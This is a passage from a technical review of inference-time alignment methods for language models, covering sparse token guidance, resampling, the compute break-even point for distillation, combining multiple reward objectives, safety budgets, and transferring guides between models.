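The entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ when three tokens split it equally. The server has already computed these probabilities, so checking the entropy adds almost no computation. If the entropy is above a threshold, the guide scores ten candidates. Otherwise, the base model continues alone. The best threshold was around 1.0 across the models tested. Choosing positions by entropy also worked better overall than choosing them at random, by their place in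 the response, or by attention patterns.

Hu and colleagues estimate that, with a guide as large as the base model, guiding every token takes about ten base-model passes per generated token, and guiding 20% of tokens takes an average of about two. These figures appear to count only the scoring of candidates. The base model's own pass adds one, and the guide must also process the skipped tokens before it can score a later one, which adds 0.8 when 20% of tokens are guided. The totals are then 11 and 3.8 passes, so guiding 20% of tokens reduces compute about threefold instead of fivefold.

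In most settings, guiding about 20% of tokens matched the quality of best-of-8, and Hu and colleagues estimate that it took a quarter of the compute. This estimate changes less under the fuller count. Best-of-8 then needs 16 passes, eight to write the responses and eight to score them, which is still about four times as much compute as guidance.

On an H200 GPU handling one request at a time, adding sparse guidance to best-of-N made it 5.5 to 18.9 times faster at matched quality, because it needed fewer responses, but roughly doubled memory use. Both systems in this test used best-of-N, so the times don't show how much slower sparse guidance is than ordinary decoding, which is how a distilled student would run.

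Sparse guidance didn't reduce quality much, and sometimes improved it. Nearly all models did best with guidance at 20% to 80% of tokens. When GPT-4o rated the responses of three models on two benchmarks, sparse guidance scored higher than full guidance in four of the six comparisons and lower in two. An exact guide at the right strength would do at least as well when applied to every token, so any decline under full guidance must come from errors in the guide or from too much strength. However, the entropy check misses bad tokens when the base model is confident in them. If the model gives a bad token 99% probability, entropy is low, so the guide isn't applied.

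Running the guide less often doesn't always make responses faster. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier with only 4 million parameters as the guide. The classifier takes the base model's internal state as input and either accepts the proposed token or rejects it in favour of the next most likely one. The method, TUSA, acts on the classifier's decision only when the classifier is confident and the token is not a common function word such as "the".

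With Llama 3.1 8B, TUSA cut guide evaluations per token by 70%, from 5.44 to 1.62, but responses took about as long as before. Generating and ranking candidates with the base model took 50.3 milliseconds per token, 94% of the total. Skipping evaluations saved an estimated 1.3 milliseconds per token, based on the measured speed of the accept-or-reject step, but the confidence and risk checks took about 1.2. The benefit was in quality. In comparisons with guidance at every token on two general benchmarks, an automated judge gave TUSA a win rate about 5 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

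### Resampling whole responses

Some methods reach for the same tilted distribution without a token-level guide, and their serving costs can be much higher. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, introduce Energy-Based Decoding, which repeatedly revises a complete response:

1. The base model writes four responses, and a reward model picks the best as the starting point.
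2. The server cuts the current response at a randomly chosen block boundary, and the base model rewrites everything after the cut.
3. The reward model scores the new version. The server always accepts an improvement, and accepts a worse version with probability $e^{\Delta/\eta}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 12 times.

This procedure samples from $\pi^*$ itself if it runs for long enough. The base model generates each revision, so its probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule and don't need to be computed. Wang and colleagues rescale the rewards on each prompt to a standard deviation of 1, then use a regularisation strength of about 0.29.

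If each revision rewrites half of the response on average, the 12 revisions and four initial drafts add up to about ten full responses. The measured times are of that order or higher:

| Base model | Ordinary decoding, objective tasks | Energy-Based Decoding, objective tasks | Ordinary decoding, open-ended tasks | Energy-Based Decoding, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6 s | 80 s | 15 s | 540 s |
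| Mistral 7B | 8 s | 66 s | 24 s | 654 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 s | 94 s | 9 s | 205 s |
| Qwen3 8B | 12 s | 128 s | 21 s | 415 s |
| Olmo 3 7B | 28 s | 626 s | 29 s | 902 s |

Energy-Based Decoding was 8 to 35 times slower than ordinary decoding, though 1.7 to 17.6 times faster than Power Sampling, an earlier method that needs no reward model. Wang and colleagues ran it without an optimised batching system, so a production server could probably run it faster. But each revision starts from the previous one, so the server can't run the 12 revisions of a single response in parallel.

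The slower responses were much better, with Qwen3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 8.8 to 44.5. The size of the reward model had no consistent effect on response time. With Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500, a response took 66 seconds with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 51 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter one. A reward model runs only 16 times per question and can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, whereas a guide has to run every time the model generates a token.

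### The break-even volume

Distillation by fine-tuning on guided text has two computing costs. The guided model has to write the training text, and the student has to train on it. Training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. With $D$ training tokens, each used once, the total is $D(8N + 2kG)$. Every token that the student later serves saves $2kG$, so the number of served tokens needed to recover the cost is

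$$T = \frac{D(8N + 2kG)}{2kG} = D\left(1 + \frac{4N}{kG}\right).$$

Suppose a developer distils 100,000 guided responses of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter guide scoring 15 candidates per token, generating the responses takes $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and training on them takes $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. The distilled model runs without the guide, which saves 30 GFLOP per token, so the savings match the total of $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP after about 160 million served tokens. A service that generates 10,000 responses of this length a day would reach that point in about a month.

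This is an idealised estimate. It counts only arithmetic, and it assumes that one training run is enough and that the student is as good as the guided model. The same calculation for other systems, with the same amount of training text, gives very different volumes:

| System | Extra GFLOP per token | Cost of distillation (FLOP) | Break-even volume (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base, ten times the work through resampling | 144 | $1.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 72 million |
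| 8B base, 1B guide, 15 candidates | 30 | $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ | 160 million |
| The same guide at 20% of tokens | 7.6 | $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 470 million |
| 70B base, 1B guide, 20 candidates | 40 | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 750 million |
| 8B base, 1B whole-vocabulary guide | 2 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 1.7 billion |
| 8B base, 4M-parameter guide | 0.04 | $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 74 billion |

Reducing the compute needed to run the guide weakens the case for distillation. Switching from 15 separate scores to whole-vocabulary scoring removes 28 of the 30 extra GFLOP without training a student. A larger base model also weakens the case, because the student takes more compute to train while the guide takes the same amount to run.

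The break-even volume also depends on the training recipe. In the 15-candidate example, three passes over the data would raise it to about 320 million tokens. Discarding three-quarters of the guided responses as incorrect, and generating enough to replace them, would raise it to about 390 million. On-policy distillation for the same number of tokens breaks even at about 185 million, because the student generates the text and the base model and guide must then process it too.

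If the developer counts GPU time, the answer also depends on batch size. On the GPU from the latency example, distillation takes about 3.3 hours if the developer generates the training text in large batches. When the service runs batches of 16 or more, the student saves 0.075 milliseconds of GPU time per token, so the break-even volume is again about 160 million tokens. With one request at a time, the student saves 0.67 milliseconds per token, because the server would otherwise read the guide's weights for every token of a single response. The break-even volume is then about 18 million tokens.

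A real project will probably take more than 3.3 GPU-hours, because the developer has to choose a learning rate and an amount of data, compare checkpoints, and test the student for lost accuracy and diversity. If this work takes another 100 GPU-hours, the break-even volume in the busy service rises to about 5 billion tokens, and staff time could easily cost more than the GPUs. Training the guide doesn't affect the comparison, since distillation needs a guide too.

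The savings are smaller than these figures if the student loses some of the guided model's quality. Students in earlier comparisons kept between 57% and 94% of the gain from guidance. The developer could use some of the savings to make up the difference, since one guided response with 15 candidates takes as much arithmetic as almost three student responses.

A developer who changes the reward or base model usually has to retrain the guide, and one who serves a student also has to distil again. Distillation therefore pays for itself only if the student reaches the break-even volume before the next change. At 10,000 responses a day, a student that replaces the 15-candidate guide would barely recover its computing cost if the developer changed the reward every month, even if tuning and tests cost nothing.

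## Combining objectives and adjusting their weights

The break-even estimates for a student assume that the reward stays the same for weeks or months. In a service with many users, the reward may need to change with every request, because one person cares mostly about detailed answers and another about caution or humour. Let $R_1,\dots,R_M$ be the separate rewards and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ a user's weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. The goal is to maximise the combined reward $R_\lambda = \sum_m \lambda_m R_m$ minus the usual KL penalty.

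Guides look well suited to this. A developer trains one guide per objective, and the server adds up their scores using the weights that arrive with the request. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with a frozen model, one token-level reward model per objective and a weight vector from the user. The rule in MAVIS is

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\beta \sum_{m} \lambda_m Q_m(x, y_{<t}, y_t)\right),$$

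where $\beta$ sets the strength of guidance and takes the place of $1/\eta$.

Each objective still needs its own trained guide, which *MATO* (2026) calls costly when preferences evolve and new objectives emerge. Training the first set takes relatively little work, because every guide can be trained on the same base-model responses once each reward model has scored them. The method also depends on the sum of the guides' scores being the right score for a token, which is generally not true for soft values.

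### Where addition is exact

For complete responses, adding rewards is exact. Let $\pi^*_m$ be the optimum for objective $m$ alone, which tilts the base model by $R_m$. Multiplying these optima together, each raised to the power of its weight, gives

$$\prod_m \pi^*_m(y \mid x)^{\lambda_m} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_m \lambda_m R_m(x,y)\right),$$

which is the optimum for the combined reward. The base model appears once on the right because the weights sum to one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this result for KL and for a wider family of divergences.

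The weighted sum of the objectives' ordinary values is also exactly the ordinary value for the combined reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. That value is still the wrong guide, as the two-branch tree showed.

### Why soft values do not add

The soft value contains an average of exponentials, and adding rewards multiplies the exponentials. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives

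$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_m e^{\lambda_m R_m/\eta}\Big] \;\le\; \prod_m \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R_m/\eta}\big]^{\lambda_m}.$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\eta$ turns the left side into the soft value of the combined reward and the right side into the weighted sum of the separate soft values. The weighted sum is therefore an upper bound on the combined soft value. The two are equal only if the rewards differ by a constant across all continuations the base model might produce.

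Take two objectives with equal weights and $\eta = 0.1$, and compare three prefixes:

| Prefix | Rewards the base model goes on to earn | Each guide's soft value | Weighted sum | True soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.8, 0.8) always | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | (1, 1) or (0, 0), equally often | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Every response from prefix A earns a combined reward of 0.5. But each guide's value reflects the best outcome for its own objective, and no single response achieves both outcomes. Adding the guides' values therefore ranks A above B, although B is better by 0.3.

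If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, summed guidance produces A 79% of the time, with an average combined reward of 0.56. This is lower than the unguided base model's 0.65, even though both guides are perfectly accurate. The exact optimum produces A only 5% of the time, with an average combined reward of 0.79.

Each guide gives prefix A the same value as prefix C, so no formula that uses only the guides' outputs can tell the two prefixes apart. Those outputs don't show whether the outcomes that are good for one objective are also good for the other.

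Separate guides can still bound the true soft value, which is at least the weighted sum of ordinary values (0.50 at both A and C) and at most the weighted sum of soft values (0.93 at both). Guides that learn reward distributions, as in Q#, can compute both bounds, so a server could at least detect the prefixes where a conflict might matter.

### Correcting the sum

Robotics researchers met this problem before it came up for language models. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) proves that the average of two soft value functions is an upper bound on the soft value of the averaged reward, and gives a lower bound too. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) finds the exact difference for any weighting of two rewards. In text, where each token leads to one known prefix, it reduces to

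$$Q^*_\lambda = \lambda Q^*_1 + (1-\lambda)\,Q^*_2 - C, \qquad C = -\eta \ln \sum_{z} \pi^*_1(z)^{\lambda}\,\pi^*_2(z)^{1-\lambda},$$

where $z$ runs over the possible continuations. The sum over $z$ measures how much the two single-objective optima overlap. It equals 1, and the correction vanishes, if both would continue in the same way. At prefix A the overlap is only 0.013, which gives a correction of 0.43. The sum is therefore least reliable where the objectives conflict, which is also where a user's weights matter most.

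*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the sum is exact when one decision remains and that its error grows with the number of decisions left. A summed guide should therefore be more reliable near the end of a response than at the beginning, where a wrong choice does more harm.

A developer could train the correction as another guide. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the correction for any way of combining rewards is the optimal soft value of a related task, in which the model guided by the uncorrected combination replaces the base model. But each correction is specific to one combination, so new weights would require a new correction, or a correction network that takes the weights as input.

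Alternatively, one guide could learn the joint distribution of all the rewards, which would distinguish A from C and give the exact soft value for any weights. But with ten levels per reward, a joint histogram needs 1,000 probabilities for three objectives and 100,000 for five.

Separately trained soft values do combine exactly for a different kind of goal. *Will it Blend?* (2018) shows that for tasks of the form "reach either goal", the exponentials of the soft values add:

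$$e^{Q^*_{\text{either}}/\eta} = \sum_m \lambda_m\, e^{Q^*_m/\eta}.$$

Under such a goal, a response only needs to do very well on one objective, so A really is better than B. For goals that require both properties at once, the paper finds that averaging the values often gives a good approximation. In its example, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares could collect blue squares. A blue square satisfies both objectives, as prefix C does but prefix A doesn't.

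### MAVIS against retrained models

Carleton and colleagues tested the summed rule on Llama 2 7B with two public datasets. For dialogue, they traded off pairs of objectives from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For summaries of Reddit posts, they traded off summary quality against faithfulness. The most demanding baseline was PPO retrained on the combined reward for each weighting, using 10,000 prompts and weights in steps of 0.2. This baseline required 21 fine-tuned models, counting single-objective models once, while the summed rule required five small guides.

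The other two baselines combine models each fine-tuned with PPO for a single objective. Rewarded Soups (Ramé et al., 2023) averages the models' weights. Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD; Shi et al.) runs all the models and averages their log-probabilities for the next token.

Each method produces a curve of trade-offs between two rewards, and a better curve gives more of one reward for the same amount of the other. On dialogue, MAVIS matched or exceeded the curve for retrained PPO and was well above those for Rewarded Soups and MOD. On summaries, it again beat Rewarded Soups and MOD at every trade-off. Each point on a curve is an average over 300 responses.

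These curves show reward but not KL divergence. Carleton and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for different weightings, from 5.5 to 7 for mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, but list only one set of PPO settings. For helpfulness alone, MAVIS had nearly twice PPO's KL divergence at the same reward, so some of its advantage on mixtures may also come from moving further from the base model.

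With exact soft values, MOD and MAVIS are the same rule. The log-probability of a token under $\pi^*_m$ is the base model's plus $(Q^*_m - V^*_m)/\eta$, so averaging over objectives gives the base model's log-probability plus the weighted sum of soft values, up to a constant. Carleton and colleagues argue that averaging models can produce incoherent text when the models prefer incompatible tokens, and that combining values avoids this. Since the two rules are equivalent, MAVIS's lead over MOD must come from something else, such as better-trained values, stronger guidance or the way it rescales scores.

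MAVIS adds up the guides' scores for the top 15 tokens, then rescales the totals so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. With $\beta = 7$, this always multiplies the best candidate's probability relative to the worst's by about 1,100, whether their original scores differed by 0.5 or by 0.005. The effective regularisation strength therefore changes from token to token, and the output no longer approximates the optimum for any single $\eta$.

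The results don't show whether non-additivity made the responses worse. The summarization guides had one round of training, so they had learned ordinary values, which do add. The dialogue guides had up to four rounds and were closer to soft values, but no comparison isolates the effect of summing them. In one sample response, with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the model seems to have failed to resolve the conflict between the two objectives. Asked about picking a lock, it said it was confused, recommended a video demonstration and then declined to answer.

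Carleton and colleagues present MAVIS as cheaper to run than MOD, which is true only if the guides don't score each candidate separately.

### Mixing and merging fine-tuned models

MOD has the same theoretical problem as summed guides. Its formula is exact for complete responses, but the server applies it one token at a time, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge this may reduce performance. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, MOD beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of dialogue objectives, and by 12.8% overall with three objectives weighted equally. It was generally better than retrained PPO on summaries but worse at balancing harmlessness with humour. Because MOD picks the highest-scoring token at each step rather than sampling, they could not measure its KL divergence and gave example responses instead.

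MOD can also combine models of different sizes, provided they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality:

| System | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
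| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| Mixture, 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

Both mixtures reason better than any of the three models. But the equal mixture is worse at coding than every model in it, so the weights don't translate directly into abilities. Shi and colleagues report gains of 7.9% to 33.3% for the last mixture, but these are relative to the coding model. The general model is still better at mathematics than that mixture.

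A weight can also be negative, which rewards the opposite of an objective. With a weight of −4 on the model tuned for safety and 5 on the other model, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. The safety model's probabilities contained enough information to produce a harmful model without anyone training one. A server that lets users set weights therefore has to restrict the range, whether it combines models or guides.

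Rewarded Soups is cheaper to serve because it runs only one network, with weights

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_m \lambda_m\,\theta^{(m)}.$$

Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture and starting point. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights has the same effect as averaging their log-probabilities. Otherwise, a good result isn't guaranteed. Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, the best model for a mixture of rewards may not be a weighted average of the models at all. Even when it is, the right merging weights may differ from the weights the user gave the rewards.

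They also describe a simple way for merging to fail. An attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both leaves its behaviour unchanged. Averaging the flipped layer equally with the original makes every query and key zero, so the merged layer can no longer distinguish between tokens. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, but the example shows that averaging the weights of two models that behave identically can produce a model that doesn't work.

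### Training for every weighting

Fine-tuning on the combined reward avoids the addition problem, because the target is $\pi^*$ for that combination. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that maximising a positively weighted sum always gives a solution where no objective can improve without another getting worse. But training a separate model for each weighting quickly becomes impractical, because steps of 0.1 give 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

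A weight-conditioned model is a single network that takes the objective weights as input. During training, the developer samples many weightings and rewards each response according to the weighting the model was given. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts the desired objectives in the prompt. Conditional Language Policy (2024) instead extends the merging of model weights by varying the objective weighting during training. Carleton and colleagues say it achieves better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups.

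With enough capacity and training, such a model could represent the exact optimum for every weighting, and the server would run only one network. Shi and colleagues object that these methods rely on the model generalising to weightings it did not see in training, with no guarantee that it will. The choice of training weightings therefore matters, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* proposes drawing them from an adversarial distribution.

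A guide could take the objectives' weights as input in the same way. Training it would require no new base-model responses, because a developer can relabel each existing response with the combined reward under any weighting. The errors from adding soft values come from training separately for each objective, so a developer could avoid them while leaving the base model frozen.

Adding a new objective is harder with either kind of conditioned network, because the developer has to retrain the network. With separate guides or separate fine-tuned models, the developer only has to train one more.

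### Setting a weight from a safety budget

Users may not know what weight to put on safety, and a developer may not want to leave the choice to them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* starts instead from a limit on average harm. A reward model $r$ scores helpfulness, a cost model $c$ scores harmfulness, and the developer sets a budget $\tau$ for the average cost. The method, LARA, then finds the multiplier $\lambda$ for the augmented reward

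$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a price per unit of harm and can exceed 1. LARA chooses it by minimising

$$g(\lambda) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{r_\lambda(x,y)/\eta}\right] + \lambda\tau.$$

The slope of $g$ is the budget minus the average cost of the tilted model's responses. If the average cost is over budget, the slope is negative and $\lambda$ should rise. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the average cost, so a binary search finds the right value. The search needs only one fixed set of base-model responses, reweighted for each candidate $\lambda$. The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

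With Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20 selection, different budgets gave these results (lower costs are safer):

| Budget for average cost | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The constraint held at every feasible budget. The multiplier rises steeply near the limit because selection can only choose among responses the base model writes, and that model rarely writes safer ones. Near the limit, a developer who set $\lambda$ by hand could easily lose a lot of helpfulness for almost no extra safety.

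The calibration is exact for a model that tilts complete responses by $r_\lambda$. Best-of-20 only approximates such a model, which probably explains the small differences between budget and cost. For token-level guidance, the paper treats $\lambda$ as a heuristic. A limit on the average also permits rare, severely harmful responses if the others are harmless enough to keep the average within the limit.

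On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated $\lambda$ gave the best balance among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes under the same kind of cost limit, outperformed them all. The token-level methods were less harmful than the unguided model but also less helpful, so calibrating the trade-off didn't make up for their weak guides.

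When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, changing $\lambda$ barely affected the best-of-N scores. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. But it may also mean that some of the measured safety improvement is too small for a reader to notice.

### Changing the regularisation strength after training

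Users might also want to adjust the strength of guidance. Zhou and colleagues point out that a Q# guide allows this, because the server uses $\eta$ only when it converts the predicted rewards to soft values.

A guide that outputs only a soft value for one $\eta$ can't do the same. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.70, while another has a 5% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. At $\eta = 0.1$ both have a soft value of 0.70. At $\eta = 0.5$ the first still has a soft value of 0.70 but the second has only 0.14, and this difference can't be recovered from the output of a guide trained at 0.1. With a 0-or-1 checker, the server can avoid this problem by calculating the chance of success from the soft value, then using it to recompute the soft value at the new $\eta$.

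MAVIS lets users change $\beta$ during decoding, but after the first round, the guide's training labels include a KL penalty with a particular $\eta$ and come from text generated at a particular guidance strength. Changing $\beta$ adjusts how strongly the guide's scores affect the output but doesn't update the scores.

In a fine-tuned student, $\eta$ is part of the weights. The server can weaken its effect by mixing the student's log-probabilities with the base model's:

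$$\ln \pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha \ln \pi_\theta + \text{constant}.$$

For complete responses, mixing an exact student trained at $\eta$ with the base model, using weight $\alpha$ on the student, gives the optimum at $\eta/\alpha$. This is a special case of combining objectives, because the base model is the optimum for a reward that is always zero, so mixing token by token has the same error as MOD. For example, when one token leaves a 5% chance of success and another leaves none, the exact optimum at $\eta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.3. Mixing a student trained at $\eta = 0.1$ with the base model, using $\alpha = 0.2$, multiplies them by 4.1. The server also has to run both models, which gives up the main saving from distillation.

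## Replacing, transferring and removing a guide

If each objective has its own guide, a server can change the balance between objectives without retraining. People who call guides modular usually mean more than this, mostly that a guide can be updated, moved to another base model, switched off, and inspected on its own.

Adapters lie between a separate guide and a distilled student. The developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes

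$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ sets the scale. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ with $r = 8$ have 65,536 between them. A developer can distil a guided model into an adapter instead of the full weights. The server can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding $BA$ into $W$, after which it needs no extra computation.

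| Operation | Separate guide | Adapter | Distilled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Retrain the guide | Retrain the guide, distil again, replace a small file | Retrain the guide, distil again, replace the whole model |
| Move to another base model | Possible, but the values may be wrong | Needs matching layers, and usually the original weights | Needs a new distillation |
| Switch off | Skip the guide for any request | Skip the adapter, or subtract it after merging | Load the original model |
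| Inspect | Score partial responses directly | Compare outputs with and without the adapter | Compare outputs with the original model's |

### Updating and inspecting

When the reward changes, a developer can rescore the stored training responses and fit a new guide without generating text. A large change still requires collecting more data. After a new distillation, an adapter is easier to distribute than a full student because it takes up tens of megabytes at $r = 8$, compared with 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

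A developer can check a guide's predictions before using it to steer a model. For example, they can collect prefixes to which the guide assigns a 70% chance of success and see whether the base model finishes about 70% of them correctly.

Testing a guide on existing text can expose weaknesses early. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), which adds a safety module to a frozen language model. The module uses the model's internal states to estimate whether a response is harmful. On held-out text from its training sources, it ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 96% of the time. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations it had not trained on, it did so 79% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the same internal states fell from 88% to 55%, barely better than guessing. However, a module that scores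 well on existing text may still guide the model poorly.

A developer can run a similar check on a fine-tuned model if they still have the original. By the log-ratio identity, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities gives the soft advantages implied by the training. The developer can also use these differences to guide another model by adding them to its log-probabilities.

### Why the right guide depends on the base model

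A soft value is a log-average over a base model's continuations, so it changes with the base model. Suppose a problem can be solved by setting up an equation or by trying numbers. A small model succeeds 10% of the time with the equation and 40% by trying numbers, while a large model succeeds 90% and 50% of the time. At $\eta = 0.1$, an exact guide for the small model multiplies the odds of trying numbers by 4, whereas the large model's own guide would multiply the odds of using the equation by 1.8.

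If the large model is equally likely to start either way, and guidance applies only to this choice, the results are:

| Guide on the large model | Chooses the equation | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Exact guide for the small model | 20% | 58% |
| Exact guide for the large model | 64% | 76% |

A perfectly accurate guide for one model can therefore make another model worse.

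Transfer doesn't require the two models to have equal soft values, however. Adding the same amount to every candidate's value has no effect after renormalising, so a guide transfers exactly if, at each prefix,

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = Q^*_{\text{old}}(x, y_{<t}, y_t) + c(x, y_{<t}).$$

With a 0-or-1 checker and strong guidance, a guide built for an old model steers a new one almost correctly if the new model multiplies every candidate's chance of success by the same factor. Suppose two candidates lead to success 5% and 10% of the time with the old model, and 45% and 90% with the new one. The correct guide for either model doubles the odds in favour of the second candidate, so the old guide still steers the new model correctly even though it badly underestimates the new model's success rates. Transfer is also safer near the end of a response, where the value depends mostly on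 the reward and little on what the base model might write next.

A guide that outputs a value for each token in its vocabulary can't steer a model that splits text into different tokens. A guide that reads text and returns a single number can process that model's text with its own tokenizer, but a candidate token from the model may end partway through one of the guide's tokens, leaving a prefix unlike those the guide was trained on.

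Some hosted services don't support token-level guidance because they return only text, and the method needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every step. A developer can still use the guide to rank complete responses from such a service, or blocks of text if the service can continue a partial response.

### Using one guide on several models

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, provide direct evidence on transfer. Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) combines two kinds of guide. An implicit guide reweights individual tokens, using the log-probability difference between a tuned model and its untuned version:

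$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\beta}.$$

An explicit guide, trained to predict the final reward from a partial response, ranks blocks of text. The main experiments use beam search, which keeps two partial responses at each step and extends them in blocks of 30 tokens.

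If the small tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, the log-ratio identity lets the implicit guide recover that reward for complete responses, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward doesn't depend on how the small model writes, so tilting the large model's complete responses by it gives the large model's optimum for the same reward. However, IVG applies the ratio one token at a time, and each token's ratio depends on what the small model would write next.

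In small-scale tests, Liu and colleagues used guides based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to steer GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The implicit guide clearly helped make movie reviews more positive, a task where changing a single word such as "dislike" can matter. Ranking blocks with the explicit guide helped with both reviews and summaries.

They then tested larger models on AlpacaEval 2. The implicit guide came from Tulu 2, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, in versions with and without DPO. The explicit guide started from an existing reward model that they trained on a public preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

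| Target model | No guide | Token reweighting only | Block ranking only | Both (IVG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.0% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.9% | 16.1% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

The same guides improved all four models, so transfer can work. But block ranking alone provided at least 58% of each gain, and token reweighting alone had no clear effect. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the sampling error of a win rate is roughly 1 to 2 points. A second set of guides, which Liu and colleagues trained themselves from Llama 2 7B, showed a similar pattern, with IVG scores of 15.9%, 21.7%, 26.5% and 30.0%.

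Liu and colleagues saw a more serious failure when they used the explicit guide to reweight tokens. A separate reward model's average score for Llama 2 7B barely changed, from 1.24 to 1.26, but it fell from 2.05 to −8.01 for Mistral and from 1.89 to −3.58 for Mixtral. When the same guide ranked blocks instead, Mistral's score rose to 3.54. They had chosen the guidance strength on Llama 2 7B and used it for every model, so a strength poorly suited to Mistral and Mixtral may explain part of the drop. Block ranking also limits the harm a bad guide can do, because the target model writes every candidate and the guide can at worst pick the worst of a few.

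Block ranking added little time on Llama 2 70B, while token reweighting was much slower because it ran two extra 7-billion-parameter models for every token. Liu and colleagues suggest that block ranking alone may be more efficient. They did not fine-tune the large target models, to save compute, so these results don't show whether a transferred guide can work as well as fine-tuning the target directly.

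### Small guides on 70-billion-parameter models

Q# improved 70-billion-parameter models with guides of 1 and 3 billion parameters, but these gains aren't necessarily further evidence of transfer, because each guide may have been trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own responses. In the training procedure that Zhou and colleagues describe, the base model being guided generates the first round of data. They don't explicitly confirm that they followed this procedure for the 70B runs, but they also don't mention reusing a guide from an 8-billion-parameter model.

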